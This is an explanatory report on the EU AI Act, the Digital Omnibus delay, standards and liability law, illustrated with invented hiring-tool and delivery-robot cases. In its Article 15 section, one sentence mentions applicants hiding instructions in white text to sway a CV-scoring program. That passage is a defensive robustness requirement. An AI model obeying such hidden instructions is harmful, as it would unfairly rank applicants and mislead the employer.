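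Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's high-risk list. The system must do something minor, such as performing a narrow procedural task, preparing for a human assessment or improving work that a human has already finished, and it must not profile people. A program that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify.

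Kaminski and Selbst call this a significant potential loophole, because nobody checks the provider's decision in advance. They also think it encourages companies to add a human to the process, even if the human does nothing useful. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have abolished this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it with a shorter form. That was sensible, because without registration the authorities might never learn that an exempted system exists.

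### A CV-screening tool before sale

Suppose Clara runs a small software company in Vienna. Her program reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain wants to use it to fill warehouse jobs, and one of the applicants is Elif, who has spent three years at home with her children. (The example is invented and assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.) Clara's company is the provider because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer.

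Clara first has to establish the program's intended purpose, which depends on her instructions, advertising and technical documents. Filtering job applications is a listed high-risk use. She can't rely on the exemption in Article 6(3), because scoring people on how well they are likely to work is profiling.

If Clara had sold a general document sorter and the supermarket had turned it into a hiring tool, the supermarket would have become the provider, with all the duties of one. Clara would then have had to hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access. But under the Omnibus, she can avoid these duties by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn her system into a high-risk one. Many software companies will presumably add such a clause to their terms.

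**Risk management (Article 9).** Clara must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in normal use and in misuse she can reasonably foresee. One risk is that the program disadvantages mothers by marking down career breaks. A foreseeable misuse is that recruiters reject everyone who scores below 50 without looking at their CVs. She must test the program and reduce the risks until what remains is "acceptable".

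Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Clara also has to look for bias. Suppose she tests the program on 500 men and 500 women with equally good qualifications, and it shortlists 200 of the men (40%) and 140 of the women (28%). The Act sets no limit on such a gap, but US guidelines from 1978 offered a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's. Here that would be 32%, so the program would fail.

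To check for ethnic bias, Clara would need data on the applicants' ethnicity, which EU law normally restricts. The Act allows her to use it if she cannot do the check with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records. She must protect the data, share it with nobody and delete it once she has corrected the bias. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk.

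**Documentation, logs and instructions (Articles 11 to 13).** Clara must document how she built and tested the program, and keep the documentation for ten years. The program must record events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what happened. In the instructions, she must tell the supermarket how accurate the program is, where it fails and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups.

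Article 14 requires human oversight. Recruiters must be able to understand the program's limits and override its scores. Clara decides how much oversight the program needs and specifies it in the instructions. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, quoted by Kaminski and Selbst, found it strange that the 2021 draft left users with nothing to do except follow the manual. The final Act also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

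Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of **accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity**. A program that scores CVs should give two differently worded versions of the same CV roughly the same score, and it should ignore instructions that applicants hide in white text on a white page.

The requirements can also conflict. Suppose that ignoring career breaks raises the women's shortlisting rate from 28% to 36% but lowers the program's accuracy from 80% to 78%. Clara has to choose between less bias and slightly more accuracy. Most people would probably give up the two points of accuracy, but the words "acceptable" and "appropriate" don't specify how many points would be too many.

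Next, Clara carries out the conformity assessment herself, with no outside review required. She checks her company's quality management system, compares the technical file with the requirements, and confirms that her design process and her plan for monitoring the program match the file. She then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a digital CE mark and registers the program in the EU database.

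For all the listed uses except biometrics, providers assess their own systems. Providers of biometric systems may do so too if they follow harmonised standards. Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act requires outside assessment mainly for AI that threatens people's physical safety, and mostly lets providers self-certify AI that threatens people's rights.

### After the supermarket buys it

The supermarket has to follow Clara's instructions, use suitable input data and monitor how the program performs. It must tell its workers' representatives before using high-risk AI in the workplace, and tell applicants such as Elif that it uses the program in decisions about them. It also has to keep the logs for at least six months. Six months is rather short, since an applicant who begins to suspect discrimination a year later may find the records deleted.

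Clara must keep collecting data on how the program performs. Suppose the supermarket notices that the program has rejected nearly every applicant with a career break. If this amounts to unlawful discrimination, it is a "serious incident", a term that includes breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The supermarket must stop using the program and alert Clara and the authorities. Clara then has to correct the program, withdraw it or disable it. These safeguards depend on someone noticing the pattern, which no single applicant can see.

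A market surveillance authority can demand the documents and training data, order changes and take the program off the market. The fine for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. If Clara's company has a turnover of €2 million, its maximum fine is €60,000. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €10 billion could in theory pay €300 million for breaking its own duties as a deployer.

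Updates are the hardest part of AI to fit into a system designed for toys and lifts. Clara can retrain the program each month if she planned for this in her original assessment. Any other change that affects compliance or the program's purpose, such as adding a feature that scores video interviews, is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment. If the supermarket makes such a change itself, it becomes the provider.

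The Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, until someone changes their design significantly. The Omnibus clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so Clara could sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption is less useful for software than for lifts, because most software companies have to update their products often. But it gives Clara a reason not to fix a bias problem if the fix would count as a significant change.

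### Missing standards and a late delay

Harmonised standards would make all this much easier for Clara by turning words such as "appropriate" into testable requirements and giving her a presumption of compliance. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. It left out the third, ETSI, reportedly because it worried about American and Chinese influence there.

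CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and another that August. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. Clara can use it to help organise her company, but not to determine whether 28% against 40% is an acceptable gap.

Clara can assess her own program before the AI standards exist, but she risks an authority later disagreeing with her reading of the law. A toy manufacturer may be worse off. The toy rules allow self-assessment if the manufacturer follows toy standards. But if the toy contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it also follows AI standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the technical requirements. Until those exist, it would have to pay a notified body to assess the toy.

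The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, partly to deal with this problem. The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July. Some records wrongly give the adoption date as 29 May, before Parliament had voted.

The high-risk rules for listed uses, such as Clara's, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The postponement came six days before that date and moved it to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Act will not take full effect until then, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service.

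The Commission had wanted to link the start of the rules to the availability of standards, with final deadlines in case the standards never came. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But this means the rules will apply in December 2027 even if the standards aren't ready, unless the EU postpones them again. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already seen the deadline move, so some may delay preparing for the new one.

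### The fight over machinery

Parliament settled its negotiating position in March, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Negotiators expected a deal with the Council in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a disagreement over the products in Annex I delayed it. After they reached a compromise, the Council's representative promised in a letter of 13 May that the Council would approve it.

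The annex has two sections. AI in a Section A product, such as a toy or a lift, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Almost none of the Act applies directly to AI in Section B products, such as aircraft and trains, so the EU has to write similar requirements into the laws for those products. Moving a product from Section A to Section B therefore means that most of the Act no longer applies to it directly.

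Supporters of moving machinery out of Section A argued that manufacturers would otherwise face two overlapping laws, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation of 2023. Others wanted to keep products in Section A because ordinary safety laws don't deal with problems specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The Omnibus was a compromise and contains both arguments. One recital describes the AI Act as adding to the product laws "without duplicating them", and another, five paragraphs later, refers to the risk of overlaps for machinery.

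Only machinery moved from Section A to Section B. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then need only one conformity assessment, covering the whole machine, and that the AI requirements will remain.

Anna's parcel robot is probably machinery, so the EU's AI law now largely does not apply directly to the kind of robot that Parliament worried about in 2017. In theory this should make little difference to Ben, because the new machinery rules must give a consistent level of protection. They have to reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports. But the list does not include the duties of deployers, so Anna's company may have fewer obligations than the supermarket that buys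 Clara's program.

Manufacturers of other products got a smaller concession. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a product law already protects people equally well. The limits must not reduce overall protection. The dispute will probably continue over these decisions, because "equally well" is open to interpretation.

### Can a safety law protect rights?

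The most serious criticism of the Act concerns systems like Clara's. A safety regulator can accept that one brake in a million fails, because making brakes any safer would cost more than anyone would pay. Kaminski and Selbst argue that EU law does not usually treat fundamental rights this way. A court asks whether someone violated a right, not whether the number of violations was tolerable. If the program rejects Elif because she is a woman, its fair treatment of 999 other applicants is no defence.

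Marco Almada and Petit's article on the Act is about this mismatch, and its subtitle places the Act between "the rock of product safety and the hard place of fundamental rights". The difficulty goes beyond measurement, because even if Clara could count exactly how many people a hiring program wrongs, she still wouldn't know how many she is allowed to wrong.

The contrast is a little overstated, because rights law also weighs competing interests. An employer may sometimes use a test that disadvantages women if the test serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Human recruiters discriminate too, so banning every program with some risk of bias could leave applicants worse off. The Act also doesn't make discrimination lawful. An "acceptable" risk means only that Clara may sell the program, and Elif can still sue the supermarket under equality law. But the criticism is right about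 the decision to sell, because Clara judges which risk to other people's rights is acceptable and also profits from the sale.

The critics also object that private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, fill in the details. A standard on bias may in practice determine how much unequal treatment a hiring program can produce. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that this arrangement puts a "constitutional bomb" under the New Legislative Framework, which had otherwise worked well. Kaminski and Selbst call it "downright bizarre" to delegate decisions about fundamental rights to such bodies.

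The standards bodies are partly under public control. The Commission orders the standards and can reject them or write its own specifications, for example if they neglect fundamental rights. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the toy standards at issue. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Commission will protect fundamental rights strictly. They point out that the Court has twice struck down the Commission's arrangements for sending personal data to the United States for violating those rights.

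Access to the finished standard also does little to help people who want to influence it while a committee is still writing it. On 27 November 2026, Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Engineers could reasonably decide how to measure a gap such as Clara's and elected politicians how large it may be, though the choice of measure is partly political too. For example, if men and women differ in their qualifications, a program usually can't both shortlist men and women at equal rates and reject qualified men and qualified women at equal rates.

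The third objection is that many of the authorities that will supervise the Act are more used to checking products than protecting rights. In national plans from 2024, for example, Finland gave a leading role to its transport and communications agency, and Italy chose its cybersecurity agency. Other countries, such as Luxembourg and Malta, picked their data protection authorities, which have more experience with rights. An applicant's protection may therefore depend on where she lives.

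### What a rejected applicant can do

Defenders of the Act reply that it was never meant to be the only law protecting rights. Other laws continue to apply, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Act also contains some protections, several of which the legislature added after the EU's data protection regulators complained that the draft ignored the people affected by AI. The table shows how the main protections apply to Elif.

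| Rule | What it offers | Does it help Elif? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 27 of the AI Act | Some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use and report the results to the authority | No. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, credit scoring, and life and health insurance, but not ordinary employers |
| Article 85 | Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority | A little. The authority may investigate the program, but it won't award her the job or any money |
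| Article 86 | A person can demand an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | Yes, if the supermarket relied on the score and the rejection affected her significantly |
| GDPR | Information about the logic of automated decisions, limits on fully automated ones, and a right to complain and to sue | Yes, and it is probably her best tool apart from equality law |

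Article 27 comes closest in the Act to requiring a real assessment of rights, because the deployer has to identify who might be harmed and plan what to do about it. If Elif had applied to the city council instead, Article 27 would have covered her. It is hard to see why the same program should need this assessment in a council's warehouse but not in a supermarket's. The supermarket may still have to assess the risks to applicants under the GDPR, and the Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of that assessment for Article 27.

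The right to an explanation is more useful, but it is unclear whether Elif could use it today. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which grants this right and has applied since August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027.

A court in Sofia has already asked the Court of Justice about Article 86, in a dispute over automatically generated mobile phone bills. Kaminski and Selbst cite the case as a sign that questions about the Act can reach the Court through other laws, even though the Act gives people no right to sue a provider. The GDPR lets individuals sue both the company and the data protection authority, which has let the Court develop the law in individuals' favour.

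The GDPR also has a weakness, because its limits on automated decisions apply only to those made without meaningful human involvement. The supermarket will say that a recruiter made the final choice. In 2023 the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. That helps Elif if the recruiters nearly always follow the program, but she would need evidence that they do.

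The safety paperwork could help here, because Clara's test results and the supermarket's logs might show the pattern that a discrimination claim needs. The Act intends most of these documents for authorities rather than applicants, but an equality body can request them. Since the Omnibus, it has had to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the company if necessary. The reply to the critics is therefore right that Elif has rights, and some of the Act's duties could make them easier to enforce, but she must first suspect discrimination.

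### The complaint that the Act asks too much

Other critics think the Act overburdens companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", suggesting that they only gave the EU more time.

The Omnibus text largely supports Raposo on that last point. Small and some medium-sized companies get simpler forms, more of them qualify for lower maximum fines, and the duty to train staff is weaker. But Articles 9 to 15 are almost unchanged for a listed use such as Clara's, so she will have to do nearly the same work in 2027 that she would have had to do in 2026.

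It is harder to judge whether that work is excessive. The Commission's 2021 estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system is modest if the program rejects thousands of people a year, but it was made before anyone had tried to comply. The cost is largely the same whether Clara sells one copy or a thousand, so it favours her larger competitors. Good risk management and testing would be worth paying for even without a law, and a careful company already does much of it.

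Uncertainty may burden Clara more than the duties do. Without standards, she may need a lawyer to tell her what "sufficiently representative" means, and the lawyer won't know either. Kaminski and Selbst describe the Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law around a soft interior that others have yet to fill in. A company can spend months documenting a decision that the law leaves almost entirely to its judgement. This helps explain why the Act can seem too weak to people who worry about Elif and too heavy to people who worry about Clara.

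The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue further guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, only three months before Clara has to start monitoring.

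## Who pays when AI causes harm, and what became of the liability proposals?

Authorities can fine a company for breaking the AI Act, but the Act has no rules on compensating victims, as Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell notes in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act* (2025). Electronic personhood would have made the robot pay. After that idea lost support, the Commission's advisers and Parliament wanted the companies that run dangerous AI to pay, even if they had not been careless. The EU adopted neither plan. Its one new liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), makes manufacturers pay and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It should help Ben, whom Anna's parcel robot knocked over, but not Elif, whom Clara's program rejected for a job.

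### What the liability experts recommended

The Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in 2018, separate from the HLEG. The group concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that it was "not necessary" to give autonomous systems legal personality.

The experts imagined a driverless car that was itself liable for accidents. If the car had too little money, its victims would try to sue whoever profited from it, just as creditors of a company with no assets sometimes sue its owners. If the car had enough money to pay the compensation existing law provides, making it a person would be "a mere formality". This argument applies however intelligent the car is. The experts limited their conclusion to liability and took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

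Instead of personhood, they proposed strict liability for operators of technology that can cause significant harm in public places. They had in mind objects above a certain weight and speed, such as delivery robots. In one of their examples, which is nearly the same as Ben's accident, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves a factory because its sensors fail, and runs into a passer-by. The passer-by should get compensation without having to prove that anyone at the factory was careless.

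The experts defined the operator as the person who benefits from the technology and controls its risk. With a driverless car, this could be the owner, who decides where it goes (the frontend operator), or the company that keeps updating its maps and software (the backend operator). The experts wanted to hold liable whichever had more control. That makes sense as a way to prevent accidents, but Ben would have to work out which one that was before he knew whom to sue.

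They did not want strict liability in every case. They thought it unnecessary for a surgical robot, for example, because the robot stays in one room and endangers few people, and the patient usually has a contract with the hospital. But they thought the hospital should be liable for the robot's mistakes as it would be for a human doctor's. The robot would be judged against human performance until machines do better than people, and after that against comparable machines the hospital could be expected to use. A hospital might then be liable for harm caused by a robot that operates better than any surgeon, if it should have used a better robot.

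The experts also wanted to make proof easier. They recommended that manufacturers build in logging where proportionate, and that courts presume whatever a missing log would have helped the victim prove. If a defect is disproportionately hard to prove, they thought the manufacturer should have to prove that there was none. They considered compulsory insurance suitable for frequent or severe risks, with compensation funds for victims who win their claims but can't collect the money.

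### Parliament's draft law of 2020

In May 2020, Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), presented Parliament's next attempt, a draft report titled *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020). In the EPP Group's *Strict liability rules for high risk AI systems*, he argued that self-driving cars and parcel drones endanger "an unpredictable number of innocent people", so whoever deploys them should pay for harm even if they are not at fault, like the owner of a car or a dangerous animal.

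The European Parliament adopted the final resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to its legislative database. Members had been almost evenly split over electronic persons in 2017, but in the resolution they agreed that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone "building, deploying or interfering with the systems".

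Members of the European Parliament still thought it could be impossible to trace a particular harm to a particular human decision, which had been their main reason for considering electronic persons in 2017. But they now argued that nobody needs to trace the decision if the law makes the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable.

The resolution included a complete draft regulation. Article 4 would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for any harm those systems caused. The operator could not escape by proving that it had been careful or that the machine had acted autonomously, only by showing *force majeure*, meaning an extraordinary outside event such as an earthquake. Frontend and backend operators would be jointly liable, so Ben could claim the whole sum from either and leave them to divide it. (A backend operator that was also the manufacturer would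 normally fall under product liability law instead.)

Parliament used "high-risk" differently from the later AI Act, to mean autonomous systems that could hurt people at random, such as passers-by in a public square. An annex was supposed to list them all, but Parliament left it blank. Given Voss's examples, the list would probably have included delivery robots but not hiring programs.

The operator of an AI system that was not on the list would be liable only if at fault, but the court would presume fault. Anna's company could rebut this presumption by showing that it had chosen a suitable robot, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. Ben might then get nothing from the company, so his claim depended heavily on whether the missing list would include the robot.

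Operators of high-risk systems would also have had to buy liability insurance. Parliament admitted that insurers had too little data to price the risk, and wanted the Commission to work with insurers on affordable policies. Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU-wide compensation mechanism.

The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for damage to property or "significant immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss". All the victims of one accident would share these amounts. Suppose a drone falls into a crowd and injures five people, each with losses of €600,000. Their losses total €3 million, so each would receive two thirds, or €400,000. They would have to seek the other €1 million in other ways, for example by suing the manufacturer over a defect.

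Parliament's explanation for the caps does not fit its own text. In a recital, it defended limits well below those of product liability law by saying that the regulation concerned harm to "a single person" from a single operation. But Article 5 expressly divides compensation among several people.

The text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Article 5 limits compensation for injuries to €2 million, but Article 6 applies the €1 million property limit to a surviving victim's injuries. A victim who needed care costing €1.5 million could have lost €500,000 if a court had followed Article 6.

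Neither mistake affects Ben, because his €300,000 is well below both limits. The caps would also have created little moral hazard in ordinary accidents. In the earlier example, a €100,000 limit made it cheaper to leave out a sensor that would prevent accidents, but with a €2 million limit, the operator or its insurer would bear the full cost of an accident like Ben's.

### The AI Liability Directive and the need for fault

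The Commission answered in September 2022 with proposals for a new Product Liability Directive (PLD) and an AI Liability Directive (AILD). *Adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2022) set out the second, which was supposed to give people harmed by AI the same protection as other victims by making claims under national law easier to prove. It did not include the strict liability, compulsory insurance or liability caps that Parliament had asked for.

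The AILD's first tool was the disclosure of evidence. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documents and logs, but gives victims no right to see them. Under the AILD, a victim with a plausible claim could ask the company for the relevant evidence and, if it refused, ask a court to order disclosure, even before suing. The court would order only what was necessary and proportionate, and would protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove.

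The second tool was a presumption about cause. Suppose the manufacturer's instructions say that the parcel robot may only use pavements at least two metres wide, and Anna's company sends it down a narrow lane, where it hits Ben. In a claim based on fault, Ben must prove the following:

- the company broke a duty intended to protect people from this kind of harm;
- this breach influenced what the robot did;
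- what the robot did caused his injury.

The instructions and the route log may prove the first point, and a witness may prove the third. The second is harder to prove, because the robot might have hit him on a wide pavement too. Under the AILD, the court would presume this link if it was reasonably likely. Anna's company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the robot passed just as close to doorways on wide pavements. A breach unrelated to the robot's behaviour, such as a missing registration form, would not trigger the presumption.

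For systems that are not high-risk, the AILD offered no right to disclosure, and the court would presume the causal link only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. The presumption would not apply against an ordinary consumer who only switched on a machine and used it for its purpose.

Both tools applied only to "fault-based" claims, according to Article 1 in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*. If the robot had learned its habit by itself and everyone had followed the rules, Ben would get nothing under the AILD, no matter how many documents he had seen.

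Proving fault would also have depended on how precise the AI Act was. The presumption applied to the provider of a high-risk system only if the provider had breached particular duties in the Act. Elif would have had to show that Clara broke a rule about "appropriate" accuracy or bias in the data, but nobody has specified how much unequal treatment breaks it. Access to evidence would have been less useful to her if the court didn't know what the evidence had to show.

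The Commission kept fault-based liability partly because national liability laws differ a lot and the products that might justify strict liability were "not yet widely available on the market". It proposed to start by making claims easier to prove, then monitor accidents and later review whether strict liability and compulsory insurance were needed. In an earlier consultation that drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate.

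Waiting for more data is reasonable when nobody knows which machines will cause accidents. But if dangerous robots were still rare, strict liability would have burdened few companies and been in place before most accidents happened.

Another gap in the AILD would have mattered most to Elif. In recital 15, the Commission excluded damage that follows from a human decision if the AI only provided information or advice. It thought causation was no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI. That is doubtful for hiring, because if a recruiter rejects Elif after seeing a score of 38 out of 100, she still needs to know why the program gave her that score. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) includes a provider that breaks the requirements for a recruitment service among its examples of how the directive would help victims. But under the wording of the recital, the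 directive would have helped Elif only if the program had rejected her more or less by itself.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The second proposal became law as *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which keeps the manufacturer's strict liability from 1985 but changes many of the details Parliament had complained about.

Software now counts as a product, whether a customer downloads it, buys it inside a robot or uses it over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of an e-book. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a robotics company that builds such software into a robot it sells is liable for defects in the software.

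Ben can sue the robot's manufacturer and, if the navigation software was defective, the company that supplied the software. Each can be liable for the full €300,000. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, or, if neither exists in the EU, the company that stores and ships the robot. If he can't identify any of these companies, he can ask the distributor to name one of them or its own supplier. If the distributor doesn't do so within a month, it becomes liable. The same applies to an online marketplace under certain conditions.

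Anna's company is not on this list, because it only uses the robot. It would be if it substantially modified the robot and put the modified version into service. The new directive therefore largely reverses the plans of 2019 and 2020, which mainly targeted the operator. Parliament had wanted both kinds of liability and called them "two pillars" of one system.

A product can now also be defective because it lacks the safety that the law requires, and courts must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. A recital adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". In 2017, Parliament had worried that nobody would be responsible for behaviour a robot learned on its own. The manufacturer is now responsible if that behaviour amounts to a defect.

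This weakens one of the two defences that looked promising for the manufacturer in Ben's case under the old law. A manufacturer can still argue that a defect arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A manufacturer normally retains control if it can send updates to the robot. If Anna's company failed to install a safety update, the manufacturer may still escape liability for the weakness the update would have fixed, and Ben would then have to sue the company under national law.

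The other defence, that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, remains, although the liability experts wanted to abolish it for new digital technologies. The test is based on the most advanced knowledge available, not on what the manufacturer knew, and a recital extends it to the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If other robots had logged near misses at doorways for weeks, the manufacturer could hardly call the problem undiscoverable. Member states may keep existing exceptions to this defence or, under stricter conditions, create new ones, so the outcome can still depend on which member state Ben was in when he was hit.

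He still has to prove the defect, his damage and the link between them, but the court can help him. Once his claim is plausible, it can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage;
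- it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind it typically causes, the court presumes the causal link too. A broader rule for complex technology applies if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because Ben would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. He then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. If his expert puts the chance that the robot was defective at 70%, that should be enough under this rule, even in a court that normally demands near certainty and would otherwise dismiss the claim. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

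The presumption about safety rules links liability to the product-safety law that the EU chose for AI. Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026), in *EU Trends and Developments*, write that breaking the requirements for high-risk AI, in either the AI Act or the Machinery Regulation, bears directly on whether a court finds a product defective. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires machines that change their own behaviour to keep a log of safety-relevant decisions. If a newer model of the robot lacks the required log, Ben can ask the court to presume that it was defective. However, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability merely by showing that it followed the safety rules.

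Compensation has no cap, and manufacturers can't limit it by contract. Ben normally has three years to sue after he learns of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. His right to compensation generally expires ten years after the robot went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

The directive does not require manufacturers to be insured, so a manufacturer found liable may still be unable to pay. A member state may have a scheme to compensate victims when the manufacturer is bankrupt, but it doesn't have to. In 2017 Parliament wanted both compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

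The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. It compensates people, not companies, for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also compensates them for damage to property not used exclusively for work and for the loss of data not used professionally. It does not apply to "pure economic loss, privacy infringements or discrimination" by themselves. Pure economic loss means losing money without injury or damage to property.

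Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and with few exceptions they may not make the rules stricter or more lenient. The original text left out products first sold on 9 December itself, because the new directive covered products placed on the market after that date and the old one covered those from before it. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". If Anna's robot was on the market before 9 December 2026, Ben is probably limited to the 1985 rules. A lawyer could argue that a large update or the robot's continued learning has since made it a new product, and a recital of the new directive supports that argument.

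### Why the Commission withdrew the AILD

The AILD made little progress after 2022. According to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, national governments showed little interest, and people questioned whether the directive was still necessary when the new PLD would cover software. In the summer of 2024 the Commission sent Parliament and the Council a new version, which the Council of the European Union's *adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence (AI Liability Directive)* (2024) describes as an update to match the final AI Act. Voss, who by then was also in charge of the AILD, worried about overlaps with the PLD but saw enough "loopholes" in the PLD to continue.

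In September 2024 the law professor Philipp Hacker, in a study for Parliament's research service, recommended replacing the AILD with a regulation on liability for software in general. He wanted it to cover general-purpose AI and other high-impact systems, and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. This would have reduced the differences between national laws, but governments that were indifferent to a modest directive would have had to accept a much bigger law.

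On 11 February 2025, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. It gave "No foreseeable agreement" as its reason, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*, and said it would consider another proposal or a different approach. That reason was plausible for the Council, but Parliament had not yet settled its position. Its lead negotiator had started work on the rules only that month, according to Kroet (2025).

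Some people suspected American pressure. US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris on the day the Commission adopted its work programme. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says US opposition may have influenced the decision, but adds that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The speech can hardly have been the cause, because drafting a work programme takes longer than a day. Earlier American lobbying and the Commission's wish to show that it was cutting regulation might have had some effect.

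Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and, according to the law firm Wiggin, accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". He also rejected the argument that the AI Act had made the directive unnecessary. He was right, because a safety law does not compensate anyone. Industry groups called the decision a "positive and welcome development", HR Policy Global reported.

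Members of Parliament disagreed too. Coordinators on the internal market committee voted to continue working on liability, but Andreas Schwab, another German member, wanted more time to assess the effects of existing rules, according to Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations*. Despite the vote, the Commission withdrew the proposal later in 2025.

In July 2025 Parliament published a study in which Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor, argued for strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single operator responsible to the victim. His proposal is close to what Parliament requested in 2020, but it avoids Ben's difficulty of choosing between several operators. It also implies that reviving the AI Liability Directive would not be enough, since victims would still have to prove fault.

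### Three harms and four sets of rules

Three cases illustrate the differences between these laws. Ben has lost €300,000, and Elif has been turned down by the supermarket. In the third case, which is invented, Felix's furniture company uses an AI agent from a software supplier to pay its bills, and the agent misreads an invoice and sends €80,000 to the wrong account. The AILD column assumes that the directive had passed as the Commission proposed it, and the PLD column assumes that the product reached the market after 8 December 2026.

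| Harm | Parliament's 2020 draft | AILD (withdrawn) | PLD | National law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot injures Ben | €300,000 from Anna's company or its insurer if delivery robots are on the list; otherwise nothing if the company proves it took care | Easier proof of the causal link, but only if someone was at fault | €300,000 from the manufacturer if the robot was defective | Compensation from Anna's company, usually only if Ben proves carelessness, and only as far as it can pay |
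| A hiring program wrongly rejects Elif | Possibly compensation for a proven economic loss, with the supermarket's fault presumed | Access to evidence and easier proof of the causal link, but probably not if a recruiter made the decision | Nothing | Compensation from the supermarket if the rejection was discriminatory |
| An agent sends Felix's company's €80,000 to the wrong account | Nothing, because the company operates the agent itself | Perhaps easier proof against the supplier, if it was at fault and the causal link is excessively hard to prove | Nothing | The money back from the recipient, or damages from the supplier if the contract allows them |

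Ben is better off than he was in 2017. The 2020 draft would have been simpler for him, provided its list included delivery robots, because he would not have had to prove a defect and there would have been an insurer to pay. Under the PLD, he has to show that the robot was less safe than people may expect. This should not be too hard if the robot hits people in doorways. It would be harder if the robot hit Ben while swerving to avoid a child, since a safe robot might do the same.

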